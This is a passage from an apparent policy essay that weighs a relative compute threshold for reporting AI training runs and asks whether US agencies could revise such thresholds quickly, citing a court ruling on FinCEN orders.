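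A relative threshold could be a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run. A tenth of Grok 4's compute, for instance, would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of reports should stay fairly stable as the industry grows, which suits a small office. However, a single huge run would raise the threshold for everyone else, and a model with a dangerous ability would go unreported just because other companies had built something larger. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often don't publish, so a relative threshold for providers would depend on compulsory reports from developers.

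American agencies may not be able to change a threshold as quickly as these methods require. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Injunction Against FinCEN Border GTO* points out that the ruling also casts doubt on the later border orders, because FinCEN issued them under the same power. If an agency has to invite public comment each time it changes a compute threshold, the number could be out of date before it takes effect. A law that set the formula in advance, or explicitly let the agency make quick changes within a stated range, would reduce that risk.
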